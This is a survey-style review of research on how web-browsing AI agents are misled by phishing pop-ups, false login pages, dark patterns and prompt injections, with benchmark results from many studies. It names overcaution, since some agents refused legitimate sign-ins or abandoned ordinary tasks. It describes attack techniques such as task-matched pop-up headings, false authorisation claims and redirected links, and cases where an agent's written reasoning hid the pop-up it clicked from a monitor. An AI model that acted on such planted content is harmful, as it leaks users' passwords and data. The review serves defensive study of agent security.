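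Guo and colleagues also ran nine attempts on every page, three for each of three tasks. Every page produced at least one leak with each of the four models, but counting one leak in nine attempts as a success inflates the rate, so this result adds little to the 86% average.

The second experiment kept GPT-4o as the model and compared three agent designs. Browser-Use lets the model choose browser actions directly. LiteWebAgent first has the model describe an action and then matches the description to an element on the page. Skyvern divides the work among a planner, an actor and a validator that checks progress. The agents entered the false path in 84% to 94% of trials, depending on the design, while success ranged from 68% to 89% and averaged 79%. A few pages produced no leak in nine attempts with LiteWebAgent or Skyvern.

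The agent designs therefore differed more in whether they finished the false login than in whether they started it. LiteWebAgent had the lowest success rate, and Guo and colleagues suggest that its extra matching step gives it more chances to pick the wrong element or leave a field empty. They think Skyvern's planning and checking may help it complete the form. A validator can confirm that a step worked without checking whether the step was part of the task.

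### Does persistence help the attacker?

Guo and colleagues similarly conclude that a model's stronger tendency to finish a workflow can make the attack more effective, because the agent treats the false login as part of the task. After clicking the false login button, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 leaked data most consistently. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 more often left the form incomplete, stopped early or returned to the original task. The researchers attribute the difference to these interruptions rather than to better detection of the false login.

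This is plausible, but four models are too few to establish it, and the five-action limit complicates the comparison. An agent that used some of its actions elsewhere could run out before it reached the last field, and that would count as a failed attack. With a higher limit, some of those agents might have leaked the data.

Other evidence also suggests that agents can seem to resist an attack when they are too clumsy to carry it out. When Wu, Hong and colleagues moved their attacks from simple test pages to copies of real sites, the success rate fell by 12.4 percentage points, which they attributed to agents getting lost, choosing the wrong elements or crashing. Among runs that ended in either a successful attack or a refusal, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. This accidental protection should shrink as agents become more competent.

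However, persistence helps the attacker only after the agent has accepted the false prerequisite. An equally persistent agent that closed the pop-up would have carried on with the user's task. The more important question is whether newer models accept the prerequisite at all, which *LoginTrap* cannot show because none of the four models it tested is among the newest.

Another limitation is that the 86% figure applies only to agents that already hold the private data the attacker wants. Someone looking for the lowest price for a television has no need to give the agent a password, and an agent cannot type a password it never receives. The study also did not measure how often an agent would reach a copied page during normal browsing. Guo and colleagues tested defences in the user's instructions, in the agent's standing instructions and in a check on its actions. These reduced the leaks but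 did not eliminate them.

### Newer models and requests to sign in

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven mostly newer models with 15 fictional services. In one setting, the user gave the agent a link and told it to sign in, but the link led to a phishing page. Leak rates ranged from 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small, older open model. In another setting, the agent had the user's account details and was told to sort an inbox that contained a phishing email. The user had not asked it to sign in anywhere, which makes this setting closer to *LoginTrap*. The five closed models leaked data in 1.8% to 20.3% of these cases.

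These rates are far below 86%, but the tests used different setups as well as different models. The agents in *CredLeakBench* read page text rather than screenshots, and they faced emails rather than pop-ups that covered their work. Some of the lower rates also came from inaction. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked data in 1.8% of the inbox cases, but it also submitted nothing in 88.3% of the legitimate ones.

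*ScamWorld* adds evidence that newer models protect passwords better. Its agents never submitted a password, code or recovery phrase supplied in the user's instructions. But *CredLeakBench* also supports part of the argument about persistence, because after submitting a login, agents completed a follow-up page with fields for identity and financial details.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether an agent could ignore a false link and sign in at the real site when the user had a genuine bill or account problem to settle. The agents had the real address in their account records or in an earlier email. GPT-5-mini succeeded most often, in 27.7% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked nothing but never reached the real site.

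## Is a misleading page a prompt injection?

The sign-in notice in *LoginTrap* falsely stated that the site required a login, but it did not instruct the agent to abandon its task. Researchers disagree about whether to call such a notice a prompt injection. The answer affects the choice of defence, because a model that has learned to ignore commands in web pages may still act on false statements in them.

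### Two definitions

On the broad view, any untrusted page content that redirects an agent is prompt injection. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the term this way in practice in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*. They define prompt injections as adversarial instructions, but their test texts also appeal to authority or popularity. They count an attack as successful whenever the agent clicks the planted button or link, for whatever reason.

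On the narrow view, a prompt injection must contain an instruction. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) defines the attack as one that induces a model to follow instructions embedded in outside content. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies injections by features of the instruction, such as whether a reviewer could understand it once exposed and whether it takes effect only under some condition. These categories don't fit a button with a false label, which contains no hidden instruction.

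*Attacks by Content* (2025), a position paper, uses the term "attack by content" for a case the narrow definition leaves out. Like an indirect prompt injection, the attack reaches the agent through a web page or document, but it supplies false information instead of instructions. The paper argues that defences against malicious instructions are not sufficient against such attacks, and reports experiments in which fact-checking reduced the problem.

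*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) uses "prompt attack" for any attempt to influence a system built on a language model through adversarial input. It reserves "prompt injection" for prompt attacks that exploit the lack of a boundary between instructions and content.

### Three cases

Suppose a page contains an invisible instruction for the agent to forward the user's email to a stranger. This is prompt injection on either view. The attack would fail if the agent's software deleted the instruction or the model ignored it.

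A pop-up with the text "click here" is harder to classify. The text is a command from an untrusted source, but so is "Add to basket", and an agent that ignored all such wording could not shop. The pop-up usually also includes a reason to click, such as a discount or an error. The agent may click because it is following the command or because it has accepted a false claim, such as that there is an error, and someone who sees only the click cannot tell which.

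An example from *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2026), a test of manipulative web design, shows that an agent can reject a pop-up's command and still be influenced by its claim. The task was to buy the best air fryer, and the pop-up urged the agent to buy a particular one before it sold out. With a small allowance for reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose a different product. With a much larger allowance, it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the promotion might be a clue to a worthwhile product and chose the promoted one.

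The third case is the plain "Continue" button from the television search, which leads to the attacker's site. Clicking "Continue" already fits the agent's task, so the attack works without a command. This is still prompt injection on the broad view, because page content diverted the agent. On the narrow view it is closer to phishing, because the button misstates where its link goes. A filter that removed every sentence addressed to an AI model would leave the button in place.

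The broad view usefully groups attacks by their effect on the user, who loses the same password either way, but it can make a defence against commands look like a defence against every attack. The narrow distinction is more useful for choosing what to train or filter.

### The comparison with scams

OpenAI's definitions of prompt injection mention instructions, but the company treats it as a form of deception. Its *Understanding prompt injections* calls it a type of social engineering, the security term for manipulating people into giving up access or information. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than simple commands to override the model's instructions.

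Its example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, asked the assistant to submit an employee's details to another system, and claimed the assistant already had full authorisation. In testing, it worked 50% of the time with one user request. The email contained an instruction, but the false claim about authorisation made that instruction look legitimate.

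According to OpenAI, filters between an agent and the web usually miss such attacks because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. The company compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the employer sets rules and also uses software to cap refunds. This approach works for both commands and false claims, because the cap applies however the customer misled the worker.

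The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading, though the comparison fits some attacks better than others. A person is unlikely to mistake a stranger's order on a web page for one from their employer. A language model can make that mistake, so a hidden order exploits a weakness that people mostly don't have. A false label can mislead a person and a model in the same way, so the comparison is strongest for the attacks that the narrow definition excludes.

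### Ignoring commands while believing false facts

In their benchmark TRAP, Korgul and colleagues mixed commands with persuasion. They planted text in places that ordinary users can edit, such as an event's location or a profile, on copies of six popular sites. Each text combined one of seven principles of human persuasion with one of five techniques for manipulating language models. They tested these combinations on 18 everyday tasks with six models, for a total of 3,780 runs. The agents clicked the planted control in 25% of runs, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. LLaMA 4 Maverick completed only 22% of the tasks when there was no attack, so its fairly low click rate of 17% may not show that it resists manipulation.

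Each manipulation technique appeared in 756 runs. Texts telling the model to ignore its instructions succeeded least often, in about 15% of runs, while three of the other techniques succeeded in about 30%. This agrees with OpenAI's observation that simple overrides have become less effective.

In a paired test on one email task, three models clicked planted buttons in 46% to 66% of runs but planted links in 6% to 9%. Attacks also succeeded more often when they referred to the user's task. On the two most vulnerable tasks, small changes like these raised the number of successful attacks from 7 to 39 and from 14 to 35, out of 210 runs each. Korgul and colleagues caution against generalising from such a small sample. Every text combined persuasion with model manipulation, so TRAP cannot measure how well a false claim would work by itself.

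*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) offers a clearer separation. Its tool, WebDecept, has seven deceptive patterns for altering a test shop while an agent is using it. Four show a message, either standard or tailored to the user's task, in a pop-up or a banner. The fifth changes the address behind the link that the agent needs next. The sixth adds an unrequested item to the cart, and the seventh raises the total to 120% of the correct price.

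Five models each attempted 45 shopping tasks with every pattern and with two sets of safety instructions. The first set only warned that websites might not be trustworthy. The second gave specific rules, such as checking the cart for unrequested items and stopping if the total did not add up. The table shows how often agents acted unsafely in the runs that reached the deception.

| Pattern | GPT-5.1 with a general warning | GPT-5.1 with specific rules | All five models with specific rules |
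| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pop-up | 0% | 0% | 0–41% |
| Tailored pop-up | 2% | 0% | 0–89% |
| Banner | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tailored banner | 0% | 0% | 0–7% |
| Redirected link | 100% | 100% | 84–100% |
| Unrequested item in the cart | 100% | 11% | 11–27% |
| Inflated total | 100% | 100% | 75–100% |

GPT-5.1 ignored nearly every message prompting it to click, including ones that imitated a system update or an error notice. But it followed every redirected link and paid every total inflated by 20%, even when it had a rule to check the sum. It detected the overcharge more often when Shi and colleagues raised the total to 1.5 or 2 times the correct price. It failed on the 20% increase whether it received only a screenshot or also a description of the page's controls.

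A specific rule did help with the unrequested item, perhaps because the agent could compare the cart directly with the user's request. GPT-5.1 sometimes removed the item and finished the purchase, although its instructions were only to stop. But its completion rate on these tasks fell from 53% to 9%.

Not all the agents resisted pop-ups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 interacted with every tailored pop-up after the general warning, and with 89% of them under the specific rules. The redirected-link test was harder than it may seem, because the altered link was the correct next step in the task. However, the new address appeared in the accessibility tree, so the agents had a clue that a screenshot would not have given them. GPT-5.1's results show that resisting "click here" messages is a poor predictor of whether a model will check the facts on a page.

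### Evidence from dark patterns

Most dark patterns contain no text meant for AI models, because their designers were trying to influence people. This makes them useful for testing how agents respond to misleading pages that contain no injected instructions. They are also common. A 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and international consumer-protection networks found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps it examined (cited in Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*).

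*DECEPTICON* has 700 tasks with dark patterns. The researchers took 100 from real websites and generated the rest with AI models, checking the generated candidates by hand and rejecting almost 70% of them. The user's task was always achievable, and the agent could always avoid the dark pattern. The researchers counted a pattern as effective if it produced the outcome its designer wanted, whether or not the agent also finished the user's task.

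On the generated tasks, dark patterns steered four models in a simple agent framework 71% to 79% of the time. They steered two ready-made agents 68% and 60% of the time, and the 200 human participants 31% of the time. Agents completed nearly every task on versions of the same pages without dark patterns, so the pages were not too difficult for them.

| Type of dark pattern | Example | Six agents | People |
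| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sneaking | An extra already in the cart | 50–86% | 55% |
| Urgency | A false countdown | 50–88% | 23% |
| Misdirection | A confusingly worded question | 47–66% | 23% |
| Social proof | Invented popularity figures | 60–94% | 18% |
| Obstruction | A cancellation process with needless steps | 86–100% | 44% |
| Forced action | An unnecessary demand to create an account | 46–72% | 34% |

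The gap was widest for social proof, where the agents took claims about popularity much more seriously than people did. It was narrowest for sneaking, the only type on which one agent did better than people. People often overlook hidden extras too, so an agent's failure to notice one is not unique to language models.

Cuvin and colleagues also found that larger models were more susceptible. Across four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL, the effectiveness of dark patterns rose from roughly 40% for the smallest to 74% for the largest. Increasing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget 64-fold raised dark patterns' effectiveness from about 38% to 71%, but more reasoning raised it only from 67% to 70% for OpenAI's o3.

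The air-fryer example suggests that larger models may be more susceptible because they reason for longer and give more weight to whatever is on the page. A simpler explanation is that weaker models often fail to do what the page's designer wants, just as they fail to do what the user wants. The smallest Qwen model completed only about 12% of the tasks, and at least 44% of its runs achieved neither the user's goal nor the designer's. The largest completed 39%, so some of the increase in susceptibility probably reflects greater competence.

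Ersoy and colleagues found direct evidence of this effect using TrickyArena, a set of four test sites they built (a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal) with 14 dark patterns that they could switch on and off. They tested six agent frameworks on 88 combinations of a task and a single dark pattern, running each three times. With GPT-4o as the model, the agents fell for the pattern 41% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern.

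An agent has to understand a deceptive pop-up fairly well to be misled by it. The most vulnerable agents, Skyvern and BrowserUse, were also among the best at completing tasks. Ersoy and colleagues reviewed 50 runs in which weaker agents failed the task but avoided the dark pattern. In most of them, the agent got stuck or failed before the pattern could take effect. They also altered one subscription pop-up, for example by replacing its button text with images. The stronger agents often fell for the altered versions less, but they also completed fewer tasks.

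Across three of the frameworks, susceptibility also varied by model, at 51% with GPT-4o, 54% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A dark pattern that failed on its own sometimes worked when combined with others. BrowserUse ignored a political ad asking for donations when it was the only dark pattern, but clicked the ad's donation button when three overlays were also active.

Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, repeated the TrickyArena and WebDecept tests with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Without a defence, the agent still produced the deceptive outcome in 30% of TrickyArena runs with one pattern, 54% of those with several, and 38% of WebDecept runs. Some newer models engage less with misleading controls, but these results show that the weakness remains.

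The same study tested Spotlighting, a prompt-injection defence that marks outside text so that a model can tell it from instructions. It reduced the rate from 29.5% to 26.1% with one pattern, a difference of three runs out of 88, and from 37.5% to 35.6% on WebDecept. With several patterns, the rate rose from 54.4% to 58.8%. Another injection defence, VIGIL, checks actions against the user's intent before they take effect. It cut the WebDecept rate to 9.5%, but the agent then completed only 10.2% of the tasks, compared with 47.6% without a defence. The difference between the two defences supports the narrow view. Spotlighting should have helped considerably if false claims were just another kind of command, but marking outside text does not show whether it is true.

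### Can agents recognise manipulation when asked?

Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, tested an agent whose whole job was to find tricks, unlike an agent trying to complete a purchase. It visited the sites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, and followed the process for requesting one's own data under California law, stopping before it submitted anything.

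The researchers labelled 100 of the sites by hand for eight types of dark pattern and compared the agent's judgements with their labels. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, was right 70.8% of the time with only definitions and 86.7% of the time with worked examples and a reasoning procedure. Telling it to act as an auditor, without examples, did not make it more reliable. It found 73% of the real patterns instead of 60%, but the share of its reports that were correct fell from 61% to 50%.

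Even the best version found only 40.5% of the hidden-information cases, though it caught every case in which an element distracted from the user's goal. Many of the signs it missed were spread over several pages or hidden in sections it had to expand. These scores exclude the sites where the agent could not finish the process, about 13% of the labelled sites.

People did not always agree on the labels either. When two annotators first judged 20 sites separately, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. After they discussed their disagreements, agreement rose to 0.74 on the next 20 sites. Sun and colleagues point out that an identity check can be a necessary safeguard on one site and an excessive barrier on another. Some of the agent's apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable differences of judgement.

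An agent can recognise a trick and still fall for it. In one *DECEPTICON* run, an agent identified a double negative in a privacy question as deceptive, worked out what it meant, and then chose the answer that shared the user's data. The models in *ScamWorld* also fell for some tricks they had recognised.

### The same button on a shop's page and a thief's

Cuvin and colleagues define a dark pattern as a design that is deceptive or manipulative, intentional, and embedded in the site's own interface. Intent distinguishes it from a badly designed form. They treat phishing as a separate, external threat because it is not part of the site's design. A researcher who knows who built a page can apply these distinctions, but an agent usually has no information beyond the page itself.

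A shop might show a panel that requires an account before the user can see prices, because it wants email addresses for marketing. A thief might put the same panel on a copy of the shop to collect passwords. The wording and button could be identical, so the agent cannot tell the two apart from the interface alone. It needs other facts, such as who runs the site at that address and what the user has authorised.

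The right action can also depend on the user's preferences, even when the site isn't misleading. Ersoy and colleagues note that some people are happy to accept certain cookies in return for a site that works better. Clicking "Accept" would suit them but go against other users' wishes.

Sometimes the page contains no false statement. Yang and colleagues give the example of a shop that automatically adds a warranty to the cart. The checkout button is accurately labeled and clicking it is the correct next step, but the click also buys something the user did not request. This is not an injection on the narrow view, and it isn't quite a lie either, because the cart lists the warranty.

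For such cases, Yang and colleagues built a defence called Veer, which predicts what an action will do, removes the unwanted item or setting, then lets the agent continue. On TrickyArena's single-pattern tests, Veer reduced the rate of deceptive outcomes from 29.5% to 4.5%, and the agent completed 86.4% of the tasks. When the researchers set Veer to block the action instead of correcting the page, completion fell to 51.1%.

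When a real shop pushes a warranty on someone buying a television, correcting the page works because the agent can still buy the television without the warranty. A fraudulent copy of the shop offers no legitimate purchase, so the agent should leave. The agent therefore has to establish whose site it is on, and it can't rely on the buttons for this because a copied shop can show all the same ones as the real shop.

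## How often do agents fall for it in controlled tests?

In a 2024 experiment, AI agents clicked hostile pop-ups in 86% of the steps where one was on screen. In an October 2026 test, two recent models engaged with pop-ups in only 5% and 2% of trials. The experiments differed in much more than the models, so the drop is a poor measure of progress. Tests that showed older and newer models the same pages measure it better, and they suggest that some developers' models have improved greatly while others have not.

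### The first pop-up experiment

The 86% comes from a study that Zhang, Yu and Yang published in November 2024 and presented in 2025 at ACL, a conference on language technology. They added conspicuous pop-ups to two existing sets of tasks. In OSWorld, an agent works on a desktop computer, for example changing a user name in a browser's settings. In VisualWebArena, it works on realistic websites that researchers host themselves. Zhang, Yu and Yang tested five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 50 easy tasks from OSWorld and 72 from VisualWebArena. The table shows averages over the five models.

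| Test and type of agent | Steps in which the agent clicked the pop-up | Tasks completed without pop-ups | Tasks completed with pop-ups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desktop, screenshot-only | 93% | 15% | 3% |
| Desktop, screenshot-and-markup | 92% | 36% | 6% |
| Websites, screenshot-and-markup | 73% | 53% | 46% |

The 86% figure is the average of the three click rates, so it counts the desktop twice. On websites alone, the click rate was 73%, ranging from 62% for GPT-4o to 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

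The researchers also report that task success fell by 47% in relative terms, from an average of 35% of tasks to 18%. Most of the fall happened on the desktop. Agents can finish more than half of the website tasks in five steps or fewer, so an agent could waste many clicks on pop-ups and still finish within its 30-step limit.

Neither figure measures how much harm the clicks would have caused. Clicking the pop-up did nothing, and it came back at the next step if there was room for it, so one agent that kept clicking could add a dozen clicks to the total. On the real web, the first click might have opened another site or started a download, so the researchers also counted the share of tasks in which the agent clicked at least once. Where agents clicked in fewer than 20% of steps, the share of tasks was usually several times higher, because a long task gave them many chances to click.

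The researchers then changed the pop-ups one feature at a time, using GPT-4 Turbo on the desktop and GPT-4o on websites. On websites, the feature that made the most difference was a short heading that matched the user's request, which a page's author doesn't normally know. When the researchers replaced this heading with a guess at the request based on what was on screen, the click rate fell from 62% to 8% on websites, and from 93% to 54% for the screenshot-only desktop agent. The website agent clicked a generic virus warning in 1% of steps, while the screenshot-only desktop agent clicked it in 90%. An attacker who didn't know the user's request would therefore have had little success on websites with these particular pop-ups, although later researchers got high click rates without knowing the user's task.

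A pop-up's wording mattered much more than how much of the page it covered. Agents clicked blank pop-ups in less than 4% of steps, and halving the size of ordinary pop-ups made little difference. Among agents that read the accessibility tree, the click rate was 19 to 24 percentage points lower when the tree contained no text description of the pop-up. Marking the pop-up as an advertisement lowered the click rate but left it above 55% in every set-up, and a general instruction to ignore pop-ups had almost no effect.

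Some of the apparent resistance came from difficulty in locating things on the screen. When the pop-up's text no longer included its position, the screenshot-only agent's click rate fell to 11%, which the researchers attribute to this difficulty. In some successful attacks, the agent's written reasoning described the right next step and did not mention the pop-up, but the agent clicked the pop-up anyway, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed these cases.

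### Copies of familiar services

Cao and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker doesn't know the user's task, and they tracked what agents did after the first click. They presented their test set, VPI-Bench, at the ICLR conference in 2026. Each of its 306 cases imitates one of five services and contains a planted request for a harmful extra task, such as uploading a private file. The request appears in a pop-up on copies of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, in a chat message on a copy of Messenger, or in an email. The researchers note that people would usually spot such a request, but they assume that the user has stopped watching.

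The researchers tested eight agents and ran each case three times. Six agents used the open-source Browser-Use software with different models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other two used Anthropic's software for controlling a whole computer. Three language models read the record of each run and voted on whether the agent had attempted the harmful task and whether it had completed it. Their majority verdicts agreed with human labels 98% of the time on attempts and 95% on completions.

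| Agent | Attempted, pop-up sites | Completed, pop-up sites | Completed, messages and email |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browser-Use, six models | 95–100% | 49–100% | 17–77% |
| Anthropic's software, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19–59% | 17–37% | 37–46% |
| Anthropic's software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1–18% | 0–12% | 45–51% |

In their summary, Cao and colleagues report that attacks succeeded up to 51% of the time against agents that control a computer and up to 100% against browser agents. The 51% came from chat messages, while pop-ups succeeded at most 37% of the time against either computer-controlling agent. The 100% came from pop-ups on a copy of Amazon's site, where Browser-Use with Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the harmful task in every run.

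Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore did much worse in one agent than in the other. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to Anthropic's training and the extra protection in its software. The protection may have helped, but training is an unlikely explanation because both agents used the same model. The harmful tasks also differed. The browser agents attempted only the 28% of cases that needed nothing outside the browser. Judging by the percentages, there were probably 19 such cases for each pop-up site. The other agents had cases that required files or commands on the computer, which may have been harder to complete.

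The newer Claude model was also less safe than the older one when both used Anthropic's software. On the Booking.com copy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet explicitly recognised the attack in 64% of runs, compared with 17% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both recognised fewer than 16% of the attacks in email. Attacks succeeded more often when they resembled the user's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the harmful task in 97% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in 17% when the user had asked it to summarise them.

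Ying and colleagues found similarly high rates in SecureWebArena, which uses six self-hosted sites: an encyclopedia, a forum, a shop, the shop's administration pages, a classified-ad site and a code-hosting service. They tested nine models and scored each run at three stages. A language model judged whether the agent's initial reasoning went along with the attack, human experts judged whether the agent took any unsafe action, and the site's records showed whether the attacker achieved the final goal.

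Pop-ups achieved the attacker's goal in 77% to 100% of trials, depending on the model, and were the most effective of the six kinds of attack overall. The two models with the lowest rates had special training in operating interfaces. Each model faced only 30 pop-up trials, five per site, so the gap between GPT-5 at 97% and GPT-4o at 87% is three trials, too few to show that the newer model was worse.

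The rates for pop-ups changed little between the first reasoning and the final outcome, and GPT-5's stayed at 97%. With jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training, GPT-5 went along with 80% at first but completed only 40%. It may have been better at catching harmful requests than misleading pop-ups, or the pop-up tasks may have required so little after the first click that it had few chances to stop. In one example, GPT-5 read a pop-up correctly but explained away the risk, while UI-TARS-1.5, one of the interface specialists, seemed to respond only to the pop-up's prominence.

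### REEF and ANGLER

In October 2026, Huang, Lu and colleagues published a test that measures the agent's first click separately from the attacker's eventual gain. Its two parts are REEF, a set of nine simulated sites with tasks and attacks, and ANGLER, an automated attacker that uses the results of earlier attempts to revise later ones. The sites imitate Coursera, Facebook, GitHub, Headspace, JD, Skyscanner, Slack, Walmart and YouTube.

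REEF has 8,316 cases, each pairing an ordinary task with an attack. The attacks have 326 possible goals, such as publishing a post, changing an account setting or completing a purchase. The reported rates come from fewer runs, since ANGLER had 100 attempts per site against each of eight models, or 900 per model. The agents differed only in the model, and all used the same software, which supplied a screenshot, the accessibility tree and the page's address at each step.

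Programs determined the outcome from the site's recorded state rather than from the agent's own account or another model's judgement. They counted an attack as completed only if the attacker's goal was unmet at the start and met at the end. Separate checks recorded whether the agent had finished the user's task and whether it had reversed any harm.

Four of the five attack types placed the attack on the page: pop-ups, warning notices beside the normal content, advertisements, and text planted in ordinary content such as a forum post. These attacks could have two stages. The agent was first prompted to click an item, which led to a second page designed to make it carry out the attacker's goal. Engagement means that the agent clicked the first item. The fifth type placed the attack in the user's own instruction, without altering the page.

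The table shows the results for pop-ups, along with how often each agent completed ordinary tasks when there was no attack.

| Model | Engaged with the pop-up | Completed the attacker's goal | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 42.3% | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 14.0% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 69.7% | 18.6% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 69.2% | 8.0% | 67.3% |
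| GLM-5V-Turbo | 63.1% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 45.6% | 8.4% | 41.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.4% | 0.5% | 78.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 69.8% |
| All eight | 52.4% | 17.1% | 61.9% |

On average across the models, about one in three engagements led to a completed attack, a far lower share than in *LoginTrap*. About a third of REEF's goals take at least ten actions and another third take seven to nine, so the agent has many chances to get lost, run out of steps or return to the user's task.

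The models differed greatly in how often they completed the attacker's goal after engaging. GPT-4o completed it about half as often as it engaged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 engaged almost as often as GPT-4o but completed the goal in 14% of trials. The rates don't show how many of the unfinished attacks on Claude ended because it became suspicious and how many because it made mistakes. Claude was about as good as GPT-4o at ordinary tasks, so a general lack of skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

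ANGLER's use of feedback seems to have helped mainly after the first click. In tests with Qwen3-VL that covered all five attack types, removing any one of the attacker's three adaptive components lowered the share of completed attacks from 14.6% to between 10.3% and 12.0%. Engagement stayed between 39% and 41% in every version. Huang and colleagues ran the full test three times with this model, and engagement varied by three percentage points. They did not repeat the test with the other models.

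GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely took the first step an attack invited. Across all four page-based attack types, GPT-6.1 Sol engaged in at most 5.4% of trials and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at most 2.3%, with both maximums for pop-ups. Both agents completed more ordinary tasks than their predecessors, so an inability to click doesn't explain their low engagement. GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.5% completion rate for pop-ups implies at least 180 trials, so chance cannot explain the gap between its 5.4% engagement and GPT-4o's 83.3%.

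### Why the overall rates are not overlay results

Huang and colleagues lead with a different number, an average attack success rate of 20.4% across all eight models. Without adaptation, the same attacks succeeded 15.2% of the time. Both averages include attacks placed in the user's instruction, which a page's author normally cannot carry out. These were the most effective type, succeeding in 31.5% of trials.

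The difference matters most for the newer models. GPT-6.1 Sol had an overall rate of 9.7%, but a page-based attack of any type succeeded against it at most 0.5% of the time. Attacks in the user's instruction succeeded 32.5% of the time, so they account for nearly all of the 9.7%. Dividing the two figures gives the approximate share of runs that used this type:

9.7% / 32.5% ≈ 30%

A test with a different mix of attacks would have produced a different overall rate for exactly the same agent.

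ANGLER's overall success rate was only slightly lower against Claude Sonnet 5.5 (15.2% of trials) than against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (17.2%), but the results for individual attack types changed much more. With pop-ups, engagement fell from 75.8% to 2.3% and completed attacks fell from 14.0% to 2.3%. Attacks in the user's instruction became more successful, rising from 22.5% to either 32.9% or 39.8% (Huang and colleagues give both figures for the newer model). An agent is supposed to obey its user, so a model may get better at ignoring web pages without getting better at questioning text that seems to come from the user.

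Agents completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks without an attack and 44.4% with ANGLER's attacks. Some of that drop came from tampering with the user's instruction, so it cannot all be attributed to pop-ups.

### Are newer models safer?

REEF offers the fairest comparison between older and newer models because it tested them on the same sites with the same agent software. Its results suggest a large improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 5.5. ANGLER adjusted its attacks for each model, which makes the low rates more impressive because it had a chance to find an attack that worked.

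Newer models are not always safer, however. Qwen3.7-Flash and GLM-5V-Turbo also came out in 2026, and they engaged with pop-ups in 70% and 63% of trials. GLM-5V-Turbo completed the attacker's goal more than four times as often as the older GLM-4.6V-Flash. It was also much better at ordinary tasks, so the difference may simply reflect its greater ability to complete tasks.

Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tested newer models on pages that had misled older ones. Saban, who works at the AI company Patronus AI, ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 of the VPI-Bench cases each. A run counted as a failure if the agent took any of several steps towards the attacker's goal, such as going to an address where it could upload private data.

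On the pop-up sites, this happened in 1 of 30 runs, whereas browser agents with older models attempted the harmful task in at least 95% of runs on those sites. With only 30 runs, the newer models' true rate could be as high as about 17%, which would still be a large fall. Saban also used different agent software, which may account for part of the fall. With chat messages and emails, agents moved towards the attacker's goal in 5 of 20 runs, so the improvement was not equal everywhere an attacker can put a request. Real login pages stopped most of these attempts from going further, but an attacker with a false login page might have got more.

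Saban's other tests look even more reassuring but are weaker evidence. Saban wrote 56 attacks by hand, based on descriptions in earlier studies, and tried them on simulated sites. The two newer models resisted all 140 attacks on longer tasks, including 40 that altered the page, for example by rewriting form labels or button text. This count excludes a banking task with an outdated answer key. Both models stopped that task early after seeing a false notice that it was complete, and including it would make the result 2 successes in 158 attacks.

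Saban's attacks also failed against an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which followed none of them in 95 runs on longer tasks. Yet in SecureWebArena, pop-ups had achieved the attacker's goal against the same model in 28 of 30 trials. Depending on how the attacks are worded and the tasks are designed, the same model can fall for almost none of the attacks or almost all of them. A result of zero in Saban's tests is therefore little evidence of progress between generations.

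Saban argues that hand-written attacks now resemble the examples developers use in safety training, and that automatically optimised text would be more effective. A small test of this idea, with up to five attempts per combination of task and attack, also produced no successes in 100 runs. ANGLER had a larger budget but still didn't get the newest models to engage. However, it generated its attacks with a small model and could change only certain features of them, so a better-equipped attacker might do better.

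Results also differ sharply between closely related models. GPT-5 attempted the harmful task in every pop-up run in VPI-Bench, while its successor, GPT-5.1, ignored nearly all of the pop-ups in the shopping tests by Shi and colleagues. Those pop-ups could still mislead some models, since GPT-4o clicked them often. OpenAI may have changed its training between the two releases, or the shopping pop-ups may have been less effective against GPT-5.1 than those in VPI-Bench would have been. Running GPT-5 on the shopping tasks would help to distinguish between these explanations.

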